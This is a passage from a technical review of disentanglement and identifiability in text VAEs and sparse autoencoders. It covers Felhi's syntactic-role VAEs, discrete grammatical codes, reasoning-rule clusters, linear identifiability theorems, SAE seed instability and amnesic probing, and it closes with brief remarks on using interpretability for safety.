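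Colombo and colleagues measured this trade-off on Yelp by varying the weight of the penalty and training a new classifier on each finished code. As the content code lost information about sentiment, the sentiment of the output became easier to change, but the output was less similar to the original. They conclude that the penalty also removes information about content. The example with match suggests that the penalty might instead rearrange the content, so that less of it survives an edit even though the code can still reproduce the original sentence.

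Removing a property completely seems possible in some cases. In a different test, Colombo and colleagues trained a classifier on 160,000 tweets while penalising information about the author's race. With their estimators, a new classifier could predict race no better than chance, and accuracy on the main task fell by about 5%.

### Syntactic roles without labels

Models trained without labels provide a better test of what architecture alone can achieve. Felhi and colleagues trained a VAE on short descriptions of everyday scenes from the inference corpus SNLI. The model had 48 latent variables, each a vector made up of several dimensions. They generated 100 sentences, resampled each variable ten times per sentence, and recorded which parts of the output changed. One variable had the most influence on the verb, and others on the subject, the direct object and the objects of prepositions.

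None of these variables controlled just one part of the sentence. Changing the verb variable turned "a girl is holding a ball" into "a girl is riding a bike down the sidewalk", which also has a new object. The direct-object variable fit its label in only some sentences. In "a girl is holding a ball", it changed "ball" to "baby", but in "a group of people are standing in a park", which has no direct object, it changed "standing" to "dancing".

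Felhi's later model, the attention-driven VAE, has only four or eight latent variables. Each variable draws information from the words of the sentence through a learned attention query. The decoder then attends to the variables as a translation model attends to the words of the source sentence. Felhi expected this design to separate syntactic roles because translation models can align groups of words across languages with different structures.

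He trained the model on 90,000 SNLI sentences and used a parser only for evaluation. For each role $r$ and variable $l$, he calculated two kinds of influence $\Gamma_{rl}$. On the encoder side, it is the share of sentences in which the variable's attention peaks on a word in that role. On the decoder side, it is the flip rate of the role's wording when the variable changes. The concentration score compares the two most influential variables for each role, $m_1$ and $m_2$:

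$$\mathbb{D}=\sum_r\left(\Gamma_{r m_1}-\Gamma_{r m_2}\right).$$

With four roles (verb, subject, direct object and prepositional object), the maximum score is 4. A model could score well by putting every role in the same variable, so Felhi also counted how many different variables ranked first for at least one role. The table gives averages over five runs with a KL weight of 0.4. The position baseline looks for each role at its usual place in the sentence.

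| Model | Encoder: concentration | Encoder: distinct variables | Decoder: concentration | Decoder: distinct variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position baseline | 0.98 | 3.0 | – | – |
| Standard sequence VAE | – | – | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| Transformer VAE | – | – | 0.11 | 3.8 |
| Attention-driven VAE, 4 variables | 1.43 | 3.0 | 0.84 | 3.0 |
| Attention-driven VAE, 8 variables | 1.75 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 3.0 |

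The standard VAE concentrated each role in one dimension but mixed the roles together, often encoding the verb and subject in one dimension and both kinds of object in another. The transformer VAE used different dimensions for different roles, but the main dimension for each role had only a slightly larger effect than the next. The attention-driven VAE came closest to both concentrating the roles and separating them. In the four-variable run that Felhi examined in detail, the verb and the subject each had their own variable, and the two kinds of object shared one.

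The separation is still modest. A decoder score of 0.84 over four roles means the best variable for a role changes that role's wording, on average, only 21 percentage points more often than the second-best. The comparison is also uneven, because the baselines' variables are single dimensions and the attention-driven VAE's are vectors. Felhi argues that this favours the baselines, since a single dimension has less room to mix several roles, but replacing a whole vector changes more of the code, which could raise the attention-driven VAE's flip rates.

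The encoder scores beat the position baseline, so attention follows roles more closely than word position alone does. But the baseline already scores 0.98, because SNLI sentences are short and English word order is rigid. Attention also shows only which words a variable draws information from, and a variable that attends to the subject may encode only part of the information there.

Yelp reviews are about as long as the SNLI sentences but have more varied structures. On Yelp, the four-variable model's decoder score fell to 0.22, an average gap of under 6 points, while the standard VAE scored 0.49. Felhi attributes the drop to the core roles being rarer in Yelp, and so harder to learn, and to his extraction rules working best on regular sentences with a verb at the root. He also noticed that different variables controlled other structures, such as lists and conjunctions.

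Felhi allowed the latent variables to depend on each other so that the decoder would not have to repair mismatched verbs and objects, but this lowered the encoder's score to 0.42 or less with the same KL weight, and some runs failed completely. Another of his modifications, QKVAE, adds a separate variable for syntax. That variable supplies the keys for the decoder's attention and the remaining variables supply the values, so the same content can go into different sentence structures. Felhi reports that QKVAE separated roles better on the decoder side across three data sets. It transferred syntax or meaning between sentences about as well as a model trained on 50,000 annotated examples.

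These edits are good evidence that, for simple sentences, the decoder uses different groups of dimensions for the subject and the verb. Each group controls the wording of a role, which includes several linguistic properties. When Felhi swapped the subject variables of two sentences, "a woman is talking on a train" became "people are talking on a train", which changed the noun, its grammatical number and the form of the verb.

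### Discrete codes for grammatical properties

Claims about tense or number require units smaller than a whole role. Mercatali and Freitas's discrete VAE comes closer because it has one latent variable per property, each with a preset number of values. For the 37,000 sentences of dSentences, the settings include three values for tense, two for negation and 1,100 for verb-object combinations. They trained the model without labels for individual sentences.

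Knowing how many values a variable takes helps exclude some alternatives. A two-valued variable cannot encode the continuous mixture of tense and number that a rotation produces. But it can encode match, and in the even four-sentence corpus neither discreteness nor a penalty on dependence rules out a code for number and match.

The table compares the number of properties each model separated in traversals of dSentences with its mutual information gap (MIG).

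| Model | Properties separated, out of 9 | MIG, dSentences | MIG, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 4 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| β-TCVAE | 6 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| FactorVAE | 7 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Model of John and colleagues | 3 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| JointVAE | 4 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Discrete model | 8 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The discrete model is best in every column, but MIG and the traversal results agree poorly across the other rows. FactorVAE separated seven properties despite having the lowest MIG in the table, while JointVAE had the second-highest MIG and separated only four. FactorVAE's code is continuous, so a model doesn't need discrete variables to pass the traversal test. None of the models separated gerunds from infinitives.

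Neither the MIG nor the traversals show whether tense has its own variable, because the MIG averages over properties and the traversals are reported without flip rates. dSentences comes with a list of the factors behind its sentences, so the results on it are some evidence that the variables match true factors. For Yelp, Mercatali and Freitas used a parser to label gender, tense, negation, subject number and object number, which may or may not be true factors.

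The Yelp model's decoder almost certainly received more information than five discrete choices can carry. The model's five variables can take 2, 3, 2, 2 and 2 values, so a strictly discrete code has only 48 possible values, or 3.9 nats, which is far too few to specify a review. Yet the model could put "the pizza served was missing a portion" into the present tense without changing any other word.

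The training method may explain this, because it replaces each discrete choice with a vector of weights that approaches a single choice only as the temperature falls towards zero. Intermediate weights could carry information about the rest of the sentence, so the tense variable might encode more than tense, even though it nominally has only three values.

### Regions for roles and words

Giving every property its own dimension becomes impractical when properties have many values. A 32-dimensional code has too few dimensions for every noun that might be an agent to have its own, but each noun can have its own region. Two dimensions are enough to place a dozen nouns around a circle, where a straight line can separate any one from the rest. How many nouns fit in practice depends on how noisy the code is.

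Zhang's thesis applies this approach to sentences that explain scientific facts. Its basic unit is a semantic role paired with a word, such as "animal" as the agent or "require" as the predicate. Each pair has a cluster of codes, and a sentence's code lies where the clusters for its pairs overlap. For example, the code for "Animals require food for survival" lies in the clusters for "animal" as agent, "require" as predicate and "food" as the thing required.

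Zhang moves a sentence between clusters by following a path through a decision tree, which sets a series of cut-offs on individual dimensions. The published examples include changing the predicate from "cause" to "mean" and replacing "water" with "something". The path can involve several dimensions, so a successful edit supports a claim about a region of the latent space rather than a single dimension.

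Claims about regions of the latent space are weaker than claims about single dimensions, but they also require weaker assumptions. Rotating the axes moves a cluster without changing its shape, so identifiability up to a linear map is enough to support a claim about a linearly separable region.

Standard dimension scores also have a practical drawback for this kind of property. Felhi replaced mutual information with attention and flip rates because there is no agreed distribution over spans of text. Cluster tests avoid the problem because they check only whether a sentence belongs to a labelled group.

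### Clusters made with labels

A plot of well-separated clusters is less informative if the labels were used in training. Zhang's experiments used cluster labels to train an invertible network attached to an autoencoder whose own weights can stay frozen. This improved the separation of semantic roles, and tests with three kinds of classifier (nearest neighbours, naive Bayes and support vector machines) confirmed the improvement.

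An invertible map neither adds nor removes information, so the labels can only have changed how the information is arranged. Rearrangement can even replace one property in the code with another, as in the map that turned a code for tense and number into one for match and number. An invertible network trained with labels for match could approximate that map, and a plot of its codes would show two clean clusters for match, even though no grammar recognises that property.

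Clusters made with labels are therefore evidence that a network can learn to compute the property from the code and group sentences by it, but not that the original code was organised that way or that a model trained without labels would form the same clusters. MATTE's partial separation of past from present tense is more informative on these last two points, because it was trained without tense labels.

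Tests on new sentences are essential because a linear classifier can separate almost any small set of points in a high-dimensional space. It can split 33 points in 32 dimensions, or 769 points in 768 dimensions, into any two groups unless the points lie in a smaller subspace. A control task with arbitrary groups of words would show how much of the separation comes from the power of the network.

### Regions for rules of inference

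*Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) shows directly how much clusters can depend on supervision. The study covers three kinds of reasoning: mathematical derivations with seven rules (such as differentiation), syllogisms with 24 valid patterns, and scientific explanations with ten types of inference. One encoder reads up to twelve solved examples of a rule and averages their codes. A second encoder reads the rule's name and the new premise, and a classifier must predict the rule from this second encoder's code. The decoder, a retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, writes the conclusion.

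The codes formed a distinct cluster for each rule when the classifier's loss had a weight of 1.0, but the clusters largely disappeared when the weight was 0.1. The encoder's input included the name of the rule in both cases, but the model did not organise its codes by rule unless the objective rewarded it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how examples of different rules would change the encoder's parameters during training. These changes were nearly perpendicular at the higher weight, so training on one rule would interfere little with another. They overlapped more at the lower weight. This supports the claim that supervision separates the rules inside the encoder, but the decoder might still not use that separation.

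The accuracy of the conclusions is better evidence about the decoder. The table gives results in percent for the method that worked best overall, which adds the code to the queries of the decoder's attention layers.

| Model | Mathematics | Mathematics with new variables | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B without a latent code | 38.0 | 1.9 | 70.0 |
| VAE without a trainable prior | 38.9 | 2.0 | 92.0 |
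| VAE, classifier weight 0.5 | 66.4 | 1.9 | 86.0 |
| VAE, classifier weight 1.0 | 50.6 | 2.1 | 33.0 |

Clearer separation in the encoder did not reliably lead to better conclusions. A moderate amount of supervision helped with mathematics, so the latent code can be useful to the decoder. But the setting that produced clear clusters did worse than the moderate one on both main tasks, and on syllogisms it did less than half as well as the model without a code.

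A more direct test would give the decoder a premise together with the code for a different rule. If the decoder applied that rule, that would be good evidence that the region controls the choice of rule. The problem's text would have to leave out the rule's name, since the decoder could otherwise read it there.

In the middle column, where the formulas used new variables, accuracy stayed near 2% with or without a latent code. A person who has learned to differentiate can do so whatever the variable is called. Zhang and colleagues define a rule more narrowly, as a memorised pattern of inputs and outputs, and their clusters are evidence for rules only in that sense.

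## What these findings can explain about neural language models

Many text VAEs contain a pretrained language model, but a tense dimension or a cluster for a rule in the VAE's code is not enough to show that the language model represents that property. For tense, the activations behind the code must contain information about tense, and the language model must have produced such activations before VAE training. On the usual reading of "represents", the model must also use that information to predict words.

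### From the code to the model inside the VAE

A VAE often contains two language models, and the one that computes the code may be the less interesting of the two. In LlaMaVAE, sentence-T5 computes the code and LLaMA only receives it, so a cluster in the code is evidence about sentence-T5. In Optimus, BERT computes the code and GPT-2 decodes it. A successful edit to the code shows that GPT-2 has learned to respond to a vector it never received in its original training.

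The inference is partly sound for the encoder. The code is a function of the encoder's activations and random noise, so it cannot contain more information about tense than the activations do. But we learn little from this, because any activations that preserve the words of a sentence also determine its tense. The interesting claim is about how the activations arrange this information, and the VAE changes that arrangement by compressing them into a few dimensions, pulling them towards the prior, and favouring some axes through its diagonal posterior. Labels can rearrange the code further, as they did in the study of inference rules.

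Training can also change the language model itself. Li and colleagues trained both the encoder and the decoder of Optimus, and the study of inference rules retrained its Qwen decoder. Any property found in such a model may come from that training.

VAEs and language models can also need to store different properties. On the four-sentence corpus, a VAE has to store tense to rebuild the sentence exactly. A language model that only predicts the next word does not need tense, because the tense cannot be determined before the verb, and after the verb only the end of the sentence is left to predict. The language model could therefore discard tense after the verb without losing any accuracy. However, a VAE trained on activations from one of the language model's early layers, where "barked" and "barks" still differ, could devote a whole dimension to tense.

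### What would license the step

A stronger design is to train the VAE on the activations of one layer of a language model whose weights stay fixed, so that training cannot alter the model the VAE is supposed to describe. The decoder then outputs activations instead of words, which allows two further tests.

One test replaces the original activations with the VAE's reconstructions and lets the rest of the language model run as usual. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders do this routinely, and summarise the result as the share of the loss recovered:

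$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's average loss in predicting the next word, and "removed" means that a constant replaces the activations. The share depends on which constant is used. For a small dictionary on GPT-2, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.5% when the constant is zero and 87.6% when it is the average activation. A VAE's BLEU score cannot replace this test, because it measures how well a newly trained decoder reproduces the words. The share can be high even when one property is lost. Tense, for example, affects few words in a sentence, so a test for tense should also report $L$ for verbs alone.

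The other test is an intervention in which researchers change one dimension of the code, decode both the old and the new code into activations, and add the difference to the language model's original activations. Adding only the difference preserves whatever the VAE failed to reconstruct. If the dimension encodes number, changing it from singular to plural after "The dog" should make the language model, with its weights unchanged, assign a higher probability to "bark" than to "barks". Researchers could then compare how often this edit and edits to a control dimension make the plural verb more probable, which would be evidence about the language model.

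Passing both tests would show that the model responds to a direction in its activations, but not that another model with the same behaviour has the same direction or that the VAE's axes are the only reasonable ones.

### What next-word probabilities determine

Language models have an identifiability result of their own, and it is stronger than anything available for a plain VAE. A model such as GPT-2 turns the text so far, $x$, into a final vector $f(x)$, and has one vector $g(y)$ for each word $y$ in its vocabulary (strictly, for each token, which may be part of a word). The probability of the next word is

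$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}.$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models have final vectors of the same size and give the same probabilities after every text, a linear map connects their final vectors. The proof is short. For two words $a$ and $b$, dividing $p(a\mid x)$ by $p(b\mid x)$ cancels the sum in the denominator. Taking logarithms gives

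$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^{\top}f(x)=\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)^{\top}f'(x),$$

where the primes mark the second model. If the vectors have $M$ dimensions, choose $M$ pairs of words whose differences are linearly independent in both models, and make these differences the columns of matrices $L$ and $L'$. Then $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$, and inverting $L'^{\top}$ gives

$$f'(x)=\big(LL'^{-1}\big)^{\top}f(x).$$

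The diversity condition is that enough such pairs exist. It requires at least $M+1$ words, and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is far larger than that.

The map can be any invertible matrix, so it may not preserve even the angles between directions, as a rotation would. Suppose a model's final vector contains the matched code $(t,n)$, where $t$ is $-1$ or 1 for tense and $n$ is $-1$ or 1 for number. An equivalent model can hold $(t+n,\,n)$ instead, with its word vectors adjusted to compensate. Changing the tense still moves the vector along the first axis, but changing the number now moves it along a diagonal, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart instead of 90. A linear classifier can still recover tense perfectly by subtracting the second dimension from the first.

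A linear classifier can therefore read tense from the final vector in both models. But dimension 1 encodes only tense in just one of them, and the directions for tense and number are perpendicular in just one. This is why claims about directions and subspaces have better support in language models than claims about coordinates. The theorem also concerns only the vectors a model computes, and does not connect them to the factors that produced the text.

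*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have vectors of different sizes. The components of the final vectors that affect the predictions are still linearly related, but the other components can differ in any way. In the four-sentence corpus, the final vector after "The dog barked" only has to predict the end of the sentence, just as it does after "The dog barks". Any difference between these two vectors therefore lies in the unconstrained components. One model may have a clean tense direction there and another may have none, although both give every word the same probability.

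Marconato and colleagues ask when a linear property must hold in all equivalent models or in none. They consider a text followed by a question, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model has the property they call relational linearity if, as far as the relevant answers are concerned, its final vector after the question is a linear function of its vector before the question, plus a constant. A linear classifier can then predict the model's answer from the vector before the question. They prove that if one model has this property within the components that affect its predictions, every model with the same next-word probabilities has it too. The same argument would apply to a question about tense.

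### Nearly equal models and earlier layers

Both theorems require exactly equal probabilities, which trained models do not have. The formula above cannot give any word zero probability, but the four-sentence corpus requires zero for "bark" after "The dog". Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models does not guarantee similar representations. They construct pairs of models whose divergence shrinks towards zero while their final vectors stay fixed and unrelated by any linear map.

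For example, suppose two models give the correct word a probability of 99.9%. One gives two other words 0.09% and 0.01%, and the other swaps these two values. The divergence is only 0.0018 nats, but the logarithm of the ratio between the two unlikely words changes from 2.2 to $-2.2$, and Roeder and colleagues derive the linear map in their proof from such ratios. Nielsen and colleagues similarly found image classifiers that performed about equally well but had clearly different representations. They also define a stricter distance, based on the variation in log-probabilities, for which closeness guarantees similar representations. In synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer by this measure.

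Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They reduced each model's vectors to their main components and searched for the linear maps that made two models' vectors most similar. The final layers were much more similar than the three earlier layers they tested. This fits the theorem, which covers only the final layer. The result is less encouraging for most research on language models, which examines the middle layers. Later layers can undo a nonlinear map of a middle layer's vectors before the model predicts a word.

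### Sparse autoencoders face the same choice of axes

Linear identifiability leaves the axes open, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common way to choose them. An SAE rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and, in the TopK version, keeps only the $k$ largest. Older versions instead penalise the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). The language model's weights stay fixed.

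Suppose a layer of a language model holds the matched code for the four sentences, the points $(\pm1,\pm1)$. A dictionary can have four features that point right for past, left for present, up for plural and down for singular. Each sentence then activates two features, and the reconstruction is perfect. If all four directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each feature points at one sentence, and the reconstruction is still perfect. It is also perfect at every angle in between, because each sentence lies between two neighbouring directions and is a combination of them. All these dictionaries give a TopK SAE with $k=2$ zero error, so which one it learns depends on the seed.

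An L1 penalty selects among these equally good dictionaries by favoring the smallest total activation. After a rotation by $\alpha$ up to 45 degrees, the activations for each sentence add up to $2\cos\alpha$. This total falls from 2 for the dictionary of tenses and grammatical numbers, at 0 degrees, to 1.41 for the dictionary of whole sentences, at 45 degrees. The penalty therefore selects the dictionary of whole sentences, which makes the result reproducible but leaves no feature for tense.

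Leask and colleagues give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but a larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. They looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE had 2,304 features, used about four of them for each original feature, and accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

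Small dictionaries, by contrast, leave features out. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these features to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

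### How much the seed matters

Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the size fixed and varied only the seed. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, and used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one matching between two dictionaries. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both had the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

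| Study | Language model | Features | Agreement between dictionaries of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% average chance of reappearing |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | several sizes | 94% with a close counterpart |

The figures differ partly because only Paulo and Belrose require the encoder weights to match as well. The SAEs also differ. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries and larger values of $k$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind Leask and colleagues used, overlapped more than TopK SAEs did.

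A feature with a clear meaning may not reappear when a dictionary is trained again with a different seed. One of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted the feature's activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its best match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Among nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

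Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs for the seventh layer of GPT-2. They found that 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features had less effect on GPT-2's predictions. They tested this by removing features from the reconstruction and putting the result back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features raised the prediction error only slightly, even though they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because these were active less often. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones.

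The unstable features also occupied a similar part of the activation space in each run, and the main directions of that part in one run accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different axes within a shared subspace, as in the four-sentence example. To test whether this could produce the pattern, they generated data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a common plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the learned planes were similar across seeds.

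This is good support for claims about subspaces rather than single features, but the subspace in GPT-2 is large. Its effective dimension is roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions (59% to 65%), so we can know that a property lies in it and still know almost nothing about which directions matter. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their synthetic model shows one possible cause of instability and may not explain every unstable feature.

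As a control that would also suit VAEs, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Few features were stable across seeds, yet automatic descriptions of features could still score highly, presumably because even random activations reflect which words are in the text. A VAE fitted to a random network's activations could likewise separate tense, since "barked" and "barks" would still have different activations. If it did so as cleanly as one fitted to the trained network's activations, the separation would not be evidence of anything the language model had learned.

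### Attempts to make sparse autoencoders identifiable

More training data helps only up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, the share of features matching the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for a variant of TopK, and from 28% to 41% to 47% with an L1 penalty. Reconstruction quality approached the reference's with much less data.

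These percentages measure agreement with one larger run and may overstate agreement between seeds. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three matched pairs, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which suggests the runs began from the same random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion activations, and about 8% of features were still unstable. This is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that the features from a subset of the data approach those from the full data, but only if the best dictionary is unique and training finds it.

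In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) change the SAE instead. They call an SAE identifiable if independent runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same code for each input, up to the order and sign of the features. Two runs can learn the same dictionary and still encode an input differently. For example, a dictionary for the four-sentence corpus could hold both the four features for tense and number and a feature for each whole sentence. One encoder could then represent "The dogs barked" as past plus plural, and another as a single sentence feature. Both would reconstruct the sentence equally well, but their codes would share no features. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow this ambiguity even with a continuous encoder.

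Their remedies address three weaknesses. First, they allow negative activations, so one feature can replace two opposite ones. Second, a penalty keeps features that are active together, or nearly so, close to perpendicular, which excludes the combined dictionary above. Third, an encoder with several steps searches for a better code. They prove that the dictionary and codes are nearly identifiable if the reconstruction error is low and the features are close enough to perpendicular and occur in varied enough combinations.

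The table shows results for synthetic data with related features and for the language model Pythia-160M. Code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching.

| Model | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia: code overlap | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.166 |
| With negative activations | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.177 |
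| And the penalty | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.179 |
| And the multi-step encoder | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.148 |

Each change helped on synthetic data. On Pythia, allowing negative activations raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.63, but the two further changes lowered it again, and the model with the best reconstruction had the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the multi-step encoder. It could also mean that activations in a real language model do not meet the theorem's conditions. In either case, low reconstruction error does not indicate that the codes are reproducible.

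*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats all such methods as attempts to identify a generative model. A distribution $Q$ produces hidden concepts, and a second step $K$ turns them into the activations researchers observe. The framework extends Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem to cases where $K$ is random. As in the original theorem, a change to the concepts goes undetected only if the assumptions about $Q$ and those about $K$ both allow it.

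An example from Squires and Ravikumar, restated here in terms of tense, shows that models with different concepts can produce the same distribution of text when a concept's output is partly random. Suppose half of all verbs are in the past tense. One model has two concepts, past and present, each with probability 1/2, and each always produces its own tense. Another model has a concept $a$ with probability 3/4, which produces the present tense two thirds of the time, and a concept $b$ with probability 1/4, which always produces the past. The second model also gives the present tense a probability of $\tfrac34\times\tfrac23=\tfrac12$. Given a past-tense verb, the concept in the first model must be past, while in the second model $a$ and $b$ are equally likely, so no relabelling turns one set of concepts into the other. To exclude such pairs, Squires and Ravikumar require every model being compared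 to apply a one-to-one function to its concepts, followed by a random step that is the same in all the models.

### Information present and information used

A reproducible feature may still have no effect on what the model does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of information in model activations. They urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of this information.

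Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Amnesic Probing* (2021), tests whether a model uses a property by removing it and measuring how the model's predictions change. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the property from the model's activations, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats both steps until no linear classifier does better than chance. The model then computes its predictions from the altered activations. Removing the same number of random directions serves as a control. In BERT, a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property harmed the model's predictions.

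On the four-sentence corpus, the method separates number from tense. Removing number after "The dogs" raises the loss on the verb from 0.69 to 1.04 nats, because the model can no longer make the verb agree with the noun. Removing tense after the verb has no effect, even if a probe at that position predicts tense perfectly.

The method can mislead when properties are correlated. In the uneven corpus, a probe applied after "The dog" or "The dogs" can predict the tense of the next verb with 80% accuracy from number alone, so the procedure has to delete number to bring a tense probe down to chance. The loss on the verb then rises from 0.50 to 0.94 nats, and a researcher could conclude that the model relies on a representation of tense that it does not have.

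The procedure can also make the opposite error. When the two dimensions encode number and match, no linear classifier predicts tense better than chance, so the procedure deletes nothing. A model that combined the two dimensions to work out the tense would then appear not to use tense.

Some newer tests intervene on SAE features but differ in what they measure. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features associated with one class and checks whether a probe for that class fails while probes for other classes still work. This measures how separately the features store information about each class, not whether the language model uses that information. RAVEL is closer to a test of use because it checks whether an intervention changes one attribute and leaves unrelated ones alone. Showing that a language model uses tense requires a test like RAVEL, with the model's own words as the outcome.

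### Explanations that are useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose describe SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, which can help researchers even if another training run would divide the activations differently. On this view, an explanation is useful if it predicts what the model will do, including after an intervention.

SAEs can evidently learn different features and still support equally good predictions and edits. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, code overlap ranged from 0.38 to 0.63, yet the SAEs all recovered known concepts with 90.6% to 90.9% accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE trained on 5 million activations scored 0.66 on RAVEL, while its counterpart trained on 500 million scored 0.64.

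Two SAEs that reveal different mechanisms can both be correct if their dictionaries describe the same subspace with different axes, since each description translates into the other. Nelson and colleagues' objection that both cannot be correct is too strong in that case, but it does apply to more ambitious claims. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features to verify that it will never lie. A list that changes with the seed cannot support such a guarantee, because the feature that matters may be missing from the run someone inspects.

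An explanation's usefulness also depends on the text it is applied to. On the uneven corpus, the axis for the sum of tense and number predicts tense correctly 90% of the time, which may be good enough for a monitor. On the even corpus, its accuracy falls to 75%, while a true tense direction would stay at 100%. An explanation that was useful on one corpus therefore needs to be tested again on another.

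Barez and colleagues compare research orientations, including a pragmatic one, which aims at interventions for particular safety tasks, and an ambitious one, which aims at a complete account of the mechanisms. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the risks of relying on such research for safety. Their survey also covers tools that translate a model's activations into text, such as LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to do this.

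Such a translator raises the same difficulty as a text VAE. It has learned to write fluent text, so it may add details that are likely in context but absent from the activations. If it reports that a model is planning to answer in the past tense, the report could come from the word "yesterday" in the prompt. Changing the activations while keeping the prompt fixed would show whether the report changes, and whether the model's own verb changes with it.
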